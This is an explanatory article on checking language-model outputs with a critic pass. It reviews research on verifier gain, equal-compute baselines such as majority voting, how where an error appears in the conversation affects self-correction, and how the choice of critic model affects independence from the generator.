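- gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator and g is the verifier, a critic that gives only a verdict or a score. J is the average quality of a set of outputs, û_g is the verifier's score for an output, and w is a rule that turns that score into a weight. If accepted outputs get a weight of 1 and rejected outputs a weight of 0, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted outputs minus the accuracy of all outputs, calculated for each question and then averaged across questions.

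Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 models, introduced a simpler measure that pools all the questions:

- Verifier gain = share of accepted outputs that are correct − generator's accuracy

In the exam example, this is 92.3% − 80%, or 12.3 percentage points.

The gain depends heavily on the generator. When the better generator wrote only 50 flawed questions in 1,000, the same critic passed 870 questions, of which 855 were good. Checking raised the share of good questions from 95% to 98.3%. The gain fell to 3.3 points even though the critic was no worse. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides each question's improvement by the largest improvement possible. If all the exam questions are equally difficult, the relative gap is about 61% with the weaker generator and 66% with the better one.

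Verifier gain also predicts the improvement when the generator retries until the critic accepts an output. In the exam example, choosing between two versions raised the share of good questions from 80% to 89.6%. With unlimited attempts, it would approach 92.3%. Lu and colleagues compared the predicted gains with the gains from actual resampling and found closer agreement with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three.

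The prediction can fail when questions differ in difficulty. In an extreme case, the generator always answers half the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong. If a critic passes every correct answer and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, 91% of the answers it passes are correct, a verifier gain of 41 points. Resampling would produce no more correct answers, because every new attempt at a hard question is also wrong. The generation-verification gap, which compares answers to the same question, is zero.

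Verifier gain is therefore the right measure for someone who can discard outputs, such as a person assembling training data. It may greatly overstate the benefit for someone who needs an answer to every question. It also doesn't count the good outputs that the critic rejects. In the exam example, a critic that passed only ten questions, all good, would have a gain of 20 points while rejecting 790 good ones.

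Measuring the gap before any retraining also excludes gains that have nothing to do with checking. When Song and colleagues trained two mid-sized models on outputs the models had accepted, accuracy rose by more than the gap could explain, because the models had learned to put their answers in the required format. When the researchers repeated the cycle, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, perhaps because they could not recognise correct answers that they rarely wrote.

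### Where the gap is large, small or absent

The gap tends to be larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains on school and competition mathematics, 3-SAT and Sudoku, and lower gains on tests of common sense, social science and specialised natural science. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid just by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box, which is much less work than filling it in. But to check which year a treaty was signed, it needs the same fact it needed to answer the question.

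The gain from checking an answer depends more on whether there is a shortcut for checking it than on the subject. Multiplying two matrices is mathematics, but checking the product usually means multiplying them again, and Lu and colleagues did not find the higher gains on this task.

A model also has to be able to use the shortcut. Song and colleagues gave models 288 Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. Qwen-2 72B, which has 72 billion weights, solved only 8.8% of them, but its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when it kept the solutions it had judged best. The 7B version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Smaller models did benefit from checking their mathematics, although mathematics is formally no easier to check than Sudoku. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this is because training data contains many worked checks of mathematics and few of Sudoku. The very smallest models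 gained nothing from checking their mathematics either, even when they answered a fair number of questions correctly.

For factual questions, they found almost no gap at any model size. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, Qwen-2's accuracy rose from 14% at 1.5B parameters to 41% at 72B. Selecting answers by the model's own verdict changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

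Davidson and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2026. They distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, as in Sudoku, and from aesthetic ones, where a model may prefer a stronger model's writing to its own but be unable to match it. In their experiments with invented facts, a factual gap did appear, but more training usually closed it. Training on unrelated facts could reopen it, because the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts faster than they lost the ability to judge them.

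They looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. Each model had to supply the correct value, accept it when shown it, and reject an altered one. For obscure or old facts, the models could neither supply nor judge values well. For facts with somewhat more coverage, they judged values more reliably than they supplied them. They did both well for recent, widely reported facts, but not for lottery numbers from any year.

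Basketball scores from around 2013 fall in the middle range. GPT-5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of games. As a critic, it accepted the correct score for 80% and rejected an altered score for 88%. These figures need a correction for guessing, since guessing at random would get half the verdicts right but almost none of the scores. The verdicts were 84% accurate on average, 34 points better than chance.

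Suppose two people disagree about one of these scores, and one of them is right. If the model judges the two claims independently, it accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), and does the reverse 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, it accepts both or neither. These judgments are more useful than the model's own answer, which is right half the time.

At higher reasoning effort settings, the models were hardly any better at supplying facts or at judging them overall, and the GPT models became more willing to accept both correct and incorrect statements. This fits the idea that a critic can't work out a fact it doesn't know by reasoning. Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones had a wider gap between judging facts and producing them.

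Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier study saw no factual gap because the relevant facts appeared often enough in its models' training data for them to do both tasks. That seems inconsistent with an accuracy of 41% or less, although models would also show no gap on facts that had barely appeared in training. The source of the wrong answers may matter more for a critic pass. The researchers supplied the wrong scores in the basketball test, whereas the Qwen models had to judge wrong answers that they had written themselves and presumably found plausible.

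Gemma 3 27B's trivia answers, described earlier, suggest that some gap can exist on factual questions even when a model checks its own answers. About 82% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.5% of all its answers, a modest verifier gain of roughly 6 points. It still accepted two-thirds of its wrong answers.

### The equal-computation baseline

A positive gap shows that checking improves the output, but not that checking is the best use of the extra computation. A fair test compares it with another method that uses the same number of calls to the model. For example, generating an answer and then criticising and rewriting it three times takes seven calls, which could instead be used to generate seven separate answers and take the most common one.

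Saunders and colleagues compared revising a summary using the model's own critiques with other ways of improving it. The model wrote eight critiques of a summary, chose the one it rated most helpful, and used it to rewrite the summary. For the larger models, this appeared to work better than a single rewrite without a critique. It did about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the one the model rated least likely to be flawed, which took roughly the same amount of compute. Rewriting the original summary eight times without a critique and keeping the best-rated version seemed to work better still. The results were noisy, and the smaller models gained little or nothing from either kind of rewriting. Although the critiques clearly helped people find flaws, it is therefore unclear whether they were worth the extra compute when the model used them to revise its own work.

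When answers are short enough to compare, a majority vote is a simpler baseline. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested seven methods, including planning, self-criticism and debate, on models from the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Each method was compared with a vote among as many answers as the model could generate using the same total number of tokens. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. In all 18 comparisons where the model criticised, reconsidered or chose among its own answers, it scored below the vote.

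Self-Refine, a 2023 method of repeated critique and revision, had the same accuracy as a single answer in five of the six combinations of model and problem set, although it used about five to six times as many tokens. Either the critiques seldom changed the final answer, or they spoiled as many correct answers as they fixed wrong ones.

Mirzaei also separated judging from sampling. The model wrote eight answers to each of 150 problems and then picked one as the best. A program found the most common result among the same eight answers.

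| Model size | Problem set | Accuracy when the model picks | Accuracy when the program counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | School math (GSM8K) | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B | Competition math (MATH-500) | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | School math (GSM8K) | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B | Competition math (MATH-500) | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | School math (GSM8K) | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B | Competition math (MATH-500) | 71.3% | 72.7% |

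The 1.5B model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time, which suggests it was barely judging the answers. At 7B, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. These are small models with no training as critics, and a prompt asking for a separate score for each answer might have worked better, so the results don't settle the question for stronger models.

Training helps, but does not make checking cheap. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, trained an 8B model to write out a check of each solution before giving a verdict. They calculate the cost of solving a problem as:

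- Cost = S × (1 + λV)

In the experiments, a check could be twice as long as a solution, and each solution could get up to 32 checks. At that setting, generating and checking one solution takes as much computation as generating 65 without checks. Checking looked efficient when the methods were compared by number of solutions alone, because it matched the accuracy of voting with a quarter as many. With the computation for the checks included, checking needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

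Checking eventually outperformed voting because solutions beyond about the first 128 no longer changed the vote. A good critic can also select a correct answer that is outnumbered by a common mistake, which a vote can never do. This is probably why the trained critic helped most on hard problems, where its relative improvement over voting reached 30%.

The result of an equal-compute test also depends on how compute is measured. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a verifier that checks the steps of a solution with repeated answers from Qwen3-14B. The verifier wrote about 45,000 tokens per problem and read about 72,000, while a single answer involved writing about 5,300 and reading 800. With the same number of tokens as the verifier, Qwen3-14B could therefore produce 8 answers if only written tokens count, but 19 if read tokens count too.

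With the budget of eight, the voting method accepted an answer only when all eight attempts agreed. It accepted 35 answers, of which 29 were correct (83%). Over three runs, the verifier accepted 105 answers, of which 92 were correct (88%). The verifier's advantage was fewer than two problems per run, using the counting method that favours it.

Voting cannot be used for a summary or an exam question, because two good ones may share no wording. For these tasks, a fair test is to compare a critique followed by a rewrite with the same number of calls spent on new drafts or direct rewrites, as Saunders and colleagues did. A teacher could try this by asking for a second version of each question, keeping the better one, and checking whether fewer wrong answer keys get through than with a critic pass.

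## Choosing what the critic sees

The same model can review the same output in several setups, and switching between them takes little work. Suppose the teacher asked for a multiple-choice question on quadratic equations with four options, an answer key and a worked solution. The teacher could tell the model to check the question before finishing its reply, or ask for errors in a later turn of the same conversation. The teacher could also start a fresh context that contains either the original request and the question or the question alone.

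| Set-up | Critic sees the request | Critic sees the earlier conversation | Turn that holds the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply | Yes | Yes | The model's |
| Later turn | Yes | Yes | The model's |
| Fresh context with the request | Yes | No | The user's |
| Fresh context with the output alone | No | No | The user's |

The last column matters because a chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. When the teacher pastes the question into a new session, the question moves from the model's turn to the user's. The new session also leaves out the earlier conversation, including the request unless the teacher pastes that in too.

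### The same error in the model's turn and the user's turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) varied only whose turn contained a wrong answer. The error was either planted in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or included in the user's message. One of the simplest items asked for 1 + 1 and gave the answer as 3. The model objected and answered 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its reply without comment when the error was in its own turn.

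The benchmark has 286 trivial items of this kind, 1,313 solutions to school math problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and 448 longer solutions with mistakes that a language model had really made. Tsui counted how often each model still reached the correct answer and defined the blind spot as:

- Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

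Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached the correct answer on 99.7% of the trivial items when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot on those items was therefore 1 − (42.7 ÷ 99.7), or 57%. A blind spot of zero would mean the location of the error made no difference. The average blind spot across 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first was 64.5%.

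The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when moving the error helps very little. On the 448 longer solutions, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 2.0% of the errors in its own turn and 18.1% of those in the user's turn. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model still failed to recover from more than four in five errors in the user's turn.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no additional training. The 14 models' average accuracy changed as follows.

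| Problem set | Error in the model's turn | Same error followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School math with planted mistakes | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Solutions with real model mistakes | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not start to do so unprompted. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

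Tsui traces this to the example conversations that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers to ones that go wrong and then recover. In five widely used collections, the median example contained no correction markers, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm", and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two collections of text generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 markers.

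To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. On school math, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's turn. A small part of the improvement in the ratio between the two therefore came from the model getting worse at correcting the user.

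Tsui also found evidence in the activations of two models, which are the numbers a network computes at each token. Tsui recorded them at the last token of the error, and the average difference between the two conditions gave a direction that represents whose turn the text is in. Shifting Llama's activations along this direction, towards the user's turn, raised its accuracy on school math errors in its own turn from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly in another way.

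Models that reason before answering had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces recovered from 91.6% of the school math errors in its own turn and 88.9% of those in the user's. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3 14B averaged 84.3% accuracy with reasoning turned on and 11.7% with it off.

These results don't directly measure a critic pass, because neither condition asked the model to review anything. A teacher who follows up with "check this for errors" may already get much of the effect that "Wait" had. Every item also contained an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The 64.5% is specific to this design, as Tsui acknowledges, and doesn't measure the share of errors that a same-session review misses.

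### Errors that the models made themselves

The planted errors were often ones that the tested model would not have made. Tsui therefore also took wrong answers that three small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, had produced and left uncorrected. He then put each model's own wrong answer in the user's message. The models reached the correct answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions.

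The contrast can be large. When the error was in the user's turn, Qwen2.5 7B recovered from 89.5% of planted school math mistakes but only 6.4% of its own mistakes on a separate set of problems. That set included olympiad questions, which are much harder than school math, but the figure was still only 12.5% without the hardest questions, based on 64 cases.

Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A critic could do better because it doesn't need to supply the right answer. The test counts a model as failing if it recognises that its solution is wrong but then produces another wrong answer, whereas a critic would have succeeded by recognising the error. However, some of the recoveries may have come from answering the question a second time, and the test does not separate this from the effect of moving the error.

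The result may not hold for models stronger than the small ones tested, but it casts doubt on whether pasting an output into a new message will expose most of its errors. Moving the text can help a model use knowledge it already has, but it can't correct a misconception that the generator and critic share.

### How a visible answer affects later judgment

Seeing its own earlier answer can make a model less likely to change it, even when the model gets an explicit chance to reconsider. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. This prompt either showed Gemma's first choice or replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time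 when the first choice was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the choice was visible and the prompt gave no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

Gemma did still evaluate the question rather than just copy the visible text, at least when the error was obvious. In a simpler task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the display showed its actual choice.

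This experiment measured willingness to change an answer, not skill at finding flaws. Sticking with a first choice does no harm when that choice is right. A more useful experiment for a critic pass would test whether seeing the history makes the critic worse at telling good work from bad.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide such evidence for code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a proposed change, called a patch, resolves the issue. A model wrote a patch and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale in the same reply, in a later turn, or in a new context with the patch in the user's message. The researchers then ran the tests to see which patches were correct.

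They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A critic that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that rates every passing patch above every failing patch scores 1.

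| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | About 1 in 100 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | About 8 in 100 |
| Same reply | 0.89 | About 11 in 100 |

The difference came mainly from the failing patches. GPT-5 rated them higher when it had just written them, while its ratings of passing patches rose less. If a developer accepts every patch rated at least 7, these higher ratings lead them to accept more failing patches without accepting many more passing ones.

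The follow-up prompt impaired the ratings only when the model had written the patch itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even with the patch in a previous model turn, which suggests that the follow-up prompt was not simply a worse prompt. A developer who tests a follow-up critic on a fixed set of patches from another model could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own patches.

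Reasoning nearly removed the blind spot in Tsui's test, but GPT-5 showed this difference even though it is a reasoning model. The discrepancy may arise because Tsui put text the model had not written into its turn, whereas Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5 rate a patch it had written.

Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect by itself. The researchers put the patch in a new context and told the reviewing model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these three conditions. The test used insecure patches, and the models rated security risk, not correctness. The results suggest that the teacher does not need to disguise the source of an exam question when pasting it into a new session.

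Kumaran and colleagues found that a stated author did matter in their task. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). The two findings are compatible if the conversation makes a model favor its earlier answer, and a label can remove that preference but not create it. No experiment has tested that explanation directly, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

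The new-context prompt in the code experiment included the issue description, so the critic saw the request in a fresh context. The result is good evidence for moving a review out of the generating conversation, at least when the output is a short patch, but it isn't evidence about whether to withhold the request. Khullar and colleagues also note that their prompts were simple and that they did not test long, many-step agent sessions.

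### A fresh session compared with the original one

Song's *Cross-Context Review* comes closest to the teacher's choice, because the critic had to find and describe errors in finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each: a factual error, a contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. For instance, the factual error in a function that counts business days made Saturday a working day.

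The same model reviewed each item three times in each of four set-ups. Two set-ups used the original session, one with a single review and the other with a second review after the first. The other two used fresh contexts, one with the original request and one without it. The revised version of the paper reports the averages for these set-ups.

| Set-up | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
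| Fresh context with the output alone | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, single review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Song found that the fresh context with the output alone was reliably better than the second review in the original session (p = 0.004). It was not reliably better than the single review in the original session (p = 0.26) or the fresh context with the request (p = 0.057). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the set-ups were equally good.

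The paper's first version made a stronger claim, based on the first of the three runs. In that run, reviewing the output alone in a fresh context scored 37.2%, well ahead of the rest, but it scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two and did not come first in either. Its score in the third run was about the same as that of the second review in the original session (23.9%). Even the one remaining difference is therefore an average over quite inconsistent runs.

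Song also excluded one run of the single review in the original session. A script had produced the result files for that run, and 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script, so no one could confirm that they were unedited model output. The excluded run had an F1 of 19.4%, while the other two had 25.7% and 28.6%. With that run included, the advantage of the fresh context would have been statistically significant (p = 0.043). The remaining same-model records also lack the raw model output, and Song describes them as unverified.

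The scoring was crude as well. A program decided whether each reported error matched a planted one, with the following points:

- 3 points if the report cited the same line as the planted error, or 1 point if it cited a line within five lines of it
- up to 4 points for sharing keywords with the description of the planted error
- 1 point for naming the same type of error

Two points were enough for a match, so a critic could get credit for criticizing a variable's name on the line where a calculation was wrong. It could also lose credit for a correct report worded differently. Song did not check the program's matches by hand.

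The descriptions of the planted errors and the reviews from the original session were in Korean, but many of the fresh-context reviews were in English, which made the matching less even. An English review that located an error by section title might share too few keywords with the Korean description to count as a match, which would understate how well the fresh-context critics did. Writing in English might also have helped the model reason, so the net effect could be in either direction.

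The comparison between the original session and the fresh context with the output alone has a more basic problem, because the critic saw the request only in the original session. It is fairer to compare the two set-ups in which the critic saw the request. The single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the fresh context with the request scored 23.8%. Song did not test this difference, and the reviews differed in language, but the result does not support the idea that a fresh session helps by itself. The small lead of the output-alone set-up could be due as much to withholding the request as to removing the conversation.

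A fresh context did not lead the model to find noticeably different errors either. Song later measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, defined as the number of planted errors found in both divided by the number found in at least one. The overlap averaged 59.9% when one review came from the original session and the other from a fresh context with only the output, compared with 61.8% for two separate reviews in the original session and 52.2% for two in fresh contexts. Changing the session and withholding the request therefore affected which errors were found no more than repeating the same review did.

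### Why the repeated review did worse

The difference that held up also has more than one possible explanation. It compares a first look in a fresh session with a second look in an old one. The prompt for the second look said that something might have been missed and asked the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. A critic that followed this instruction would skip errors it had already reported and turn to less certain ones, which alone could lower its score.

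A follow-up experiment suggests that the repetition is at least partly to blame. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song moved the review to a separate session from the one that produced the work, then asked for a second round. Findings per item rose from 9.3 to 15.2, but those that matched planted errors rose only from 2.64 to 3.03, so fewer than one in ten of the additional findings matched a planted error. For one piece of code, the critic correctly reported three errors in the first round. In the second, it made seven new reports, of which one was genuine. The others included stylistic suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

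Song's explanation is that asking for more errors pushes the model to report something even when it has no good candidates left. This could happen in any set-up. If the explanation is right, a teacher who wants a second review would do better to give a new critic the question and the original neutral prompt, without the first critique, than to ask what the first review missed. However, these experiments did not isolate the effect of the prompt's wording.

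### When to include the request

A fresh context removes the conversation that might make a model more lenient towards its own work, and the code experiment shows that this can improve its verdicts considerably. Song's experiment shows no reliable gain over a single review in the original session. The two results need not conflict, because GPT-5 was rating natural errors in patches it had just written, whereas Song's critic was looking for errors planted in the text. A model's leniency towards its own work would have less effect on how it judges errors it didn't make.

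Cost is rarely a reason to avoid giving the critic a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues point out that a follow-up question can be cheaper because the provider can reuse computation from the earlier conversation. But a critic with a fresh context has less to read. Song estimates that the output and the review prompt take up about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical working session.

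Whether the critic should see the request depends on what it is supposed to check. The teacher asked for a worked solution. If the generator leaves it out, a critic that sees only the question, options and key may find nothing wrong and pass the output. A more capable critic would do no better, because nothing in the text shows that a solution should be there. The same applies if the question is about the wrong topic or is too easy for the class.

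Other omissions are visible in the output itself. A critic that hasn't seen the request can still notice that the question refers to a graph that isn't there. This may be why withholding the request did not hide omissions in Song's experiment. The critic found 19% of the planted omissions with the output alone, 13% in a fresh context with the request, and 20% in a single review in the original session. In all three conditions, the prompt asked whether anything important was missing. Seeing the request would have helped little if any reader of a tutorial would expect the missing pieces, or if the original requests never mentioned them. The differences may also be due to chance, since there were only 30 planted omissions and no significance test.

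Withholding the request from the critic can help when the output has to make sense without it. Suppose the teacher's request said that x must be a positive whole number, but the generator left this condition out of the question. A critic that has read the request may assume the condition and judge the question clear. A critic that sees only the question, as the students do, is more likely to notice that two of the options could be correct.

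Song suggests a related reason, that a critic with a list of requirements may tick them off instead of examining the work. The evidence for this is thin. When reviewers from other model families could not see the request, F1 changed by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 points, and Song did not test whether these changes were more than chance.

For an exam question, then, it makes sense to use two critics in separate fresh contexts if the teacher can run a second call. One sees only what the students will see and looks for ambiguity, contradictions and a wrong answer key. The other also sees the request and checks each requirement in turn. If the teacher can run only one call, including the request is safer, because the critic cannot detect some failures without it. GPT-5 separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly when it had the issue description.

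The teacher can give the critic the request without the rest of the conversation. This leaves out the generator's explanation of why it chose 3/2, which might persuade the critic to accept the wrong key. But the first message may no longer describe what the teacher wants. If the teacher later asked for a harder question and no worked solution, a critic that sees only the first message will report both changes as faults. The teacher should therefore give the critic a short, current list of requirements.

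## Choosing which model acts as critic

The teacher who pastes an exam question into a fresh context can use the model that wrote it as the critic, a related model such as a larger one from the same developer, or a model from another developer. This choice affects both the critic's capability and its independence, which are easy to confuse. Capability is the critic's ability to find errors, whoever made them, while independence means that it doesn't miss errors for the same reasons the generator made them.

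Suppose 200 of the generator's 1,000 questions are flawed, 120 through slips and 80 through misconceptions. The same model, acting as critic, finds 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misconceptions, or 104 flaws. A weaker model from another developer finds half of each, or 100 flaws. The outside model is slightly worse alone but much more useful as a second critic. If each review catches flaws of each kind at random and independently, one review by each model finds about 152 flaws, while two reviews by the original model find about 130.

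Suppose a stronger outside model finds 90% of the slips and 60% of the misconceptions, a total of 156 flaws. A tester who compared only the totals, 104 and 156, couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the new critic's strength, its independence or both. Most experiments that replace the critic have this problem.

A critic pass can be useful even when the same model acts as generator and critic. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several advantages that a critic can have with unchanged weights. The critic can compare attempts that disagree, look up a source to settle one claim, or follow a checklist based on past failures, which may include a requirement that every attempt left out. A different model could do all of this too, so these advantages are not reasons to prefer the same model.

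### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using a critic from a different developer gives less independence from the generator than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

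Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, after adjusting for other features of the models. Accurate models had more errors in common even when they came from different developers. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this overlap, because two models that both answer a miskeyed question correctly count as making the same mistake. A developer's name can also be a poor guide to whether two models make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

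The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A critic that solves each exam question and compares its answer with the key will make both kinds of mistake.

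Adding more critics and taking a vote may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but often too few were right to win the vote.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better sign of independence than the developer's name. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts repeatedly, then used a compression program to measure how many patterns each pair's replies shared. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share more patterns. They corrected for the mix of characters in the replies by repeating the measurement on shuffled text.

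The researchers then checked how often the two models in each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The score, corrected for chance so that zero means no more agreement than expected, averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The compression measure needs only a model's text, so it would work for models whose weights are secret. However, it predicts shared errors only modestly (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning), and the researchers tested it on shared wrong answers, not on reviews.

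### Verifying one's own answers, a relative's and a stranger's

Lu and colleagues compared the three choices in their study of 37 models and nine benchmarks. The main comparison used 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families.

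Verifier gain is the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers a verifier accepts. It was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

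To test whether similarity could explain this, the researchers used a program to turn each solution from twelve of the models into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how close each pair of models' solutions were on average. The closer the solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also shrank as similarity grew, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

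Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already checked their work while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If the generator has already caught the errors it can recognise, a second check by the same model will find few more.

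The keyword count fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the model families differ in other ways. A comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training adds some support. Training made them more accurate solvers and more useful critics of other families' answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work.

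Two features of the study make its advice to use a critic from another family less clear-cut. It counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba developed both. The comparison also changes the generator. A strong model checking its own output has few errors to remove, but its average gain across other families includes checks on weaker generators. In the exam example, the same critic's gain fell from 12.3 to 3.3 points only because the generator improved. Some of the gain from changing family may therefore come from having more errors to remove.

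The share of wrong answers that a critic accepts does not depend on the number of errors in this way, but it can depend on how subtle they are. A fair test therefore has every critic judge the same wrong answers from every generator. The tester can then separate the own-error effect, a critic's greater readiness to accept its own model's wrong outputs, from the critic's general leniency and the difficulty of each generator's errors. *Verification Mirage* used this design for questions about medical images, and the own-error effect remained.

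### When some generators' errors are harder to catch

Without such a design, a critic can seem worse at catching its own errors when those errors are just harder to catch. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find wrong steps in 3,872 chains of reasoning about sound recordings. Six of the critics had also written the chains. Four of these six did worse on their own chains than on the other models' chains, and the gap was widest for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open critics. These two were also strong at answering the questions, so their remaining errors may have been hard for any critic to spot. The other two of the six, both weaker, did better on their own chains.

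In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), how hard the errors are to catch seems to matter more than which model made them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which required proofs. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions as correct or incorrect, counting a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier error. The three models then judged one another's steps and their own.

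Gemini and GPT-5, acting as critics, both caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions. This is probably because Gemini's errors were harder to catch, not because critics are worse at catching their own errors, since GPT-5 did better on its own solutions than on Gemini's. Both critics most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, which solved only 4 of its 72 problems without a mistake.

A critic may also judge correct work differently depending on which model wrote it. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Switching the generator from Gemini to GPT-5 while keeping Gemini as critic would therefore roughly double the number of false flags per correct step.

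Critics differed much more in capability. Balanced F1 for judging steps was 85.8 for GPT-5, 83.1 for Gemini, 60.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 24.7 for GPT-4.1. The weak critics among the 29 tested failed mainly because they marked almost every step as correct. A weak critic from another developer may approve nearly everything, even if it is independent of the generator.

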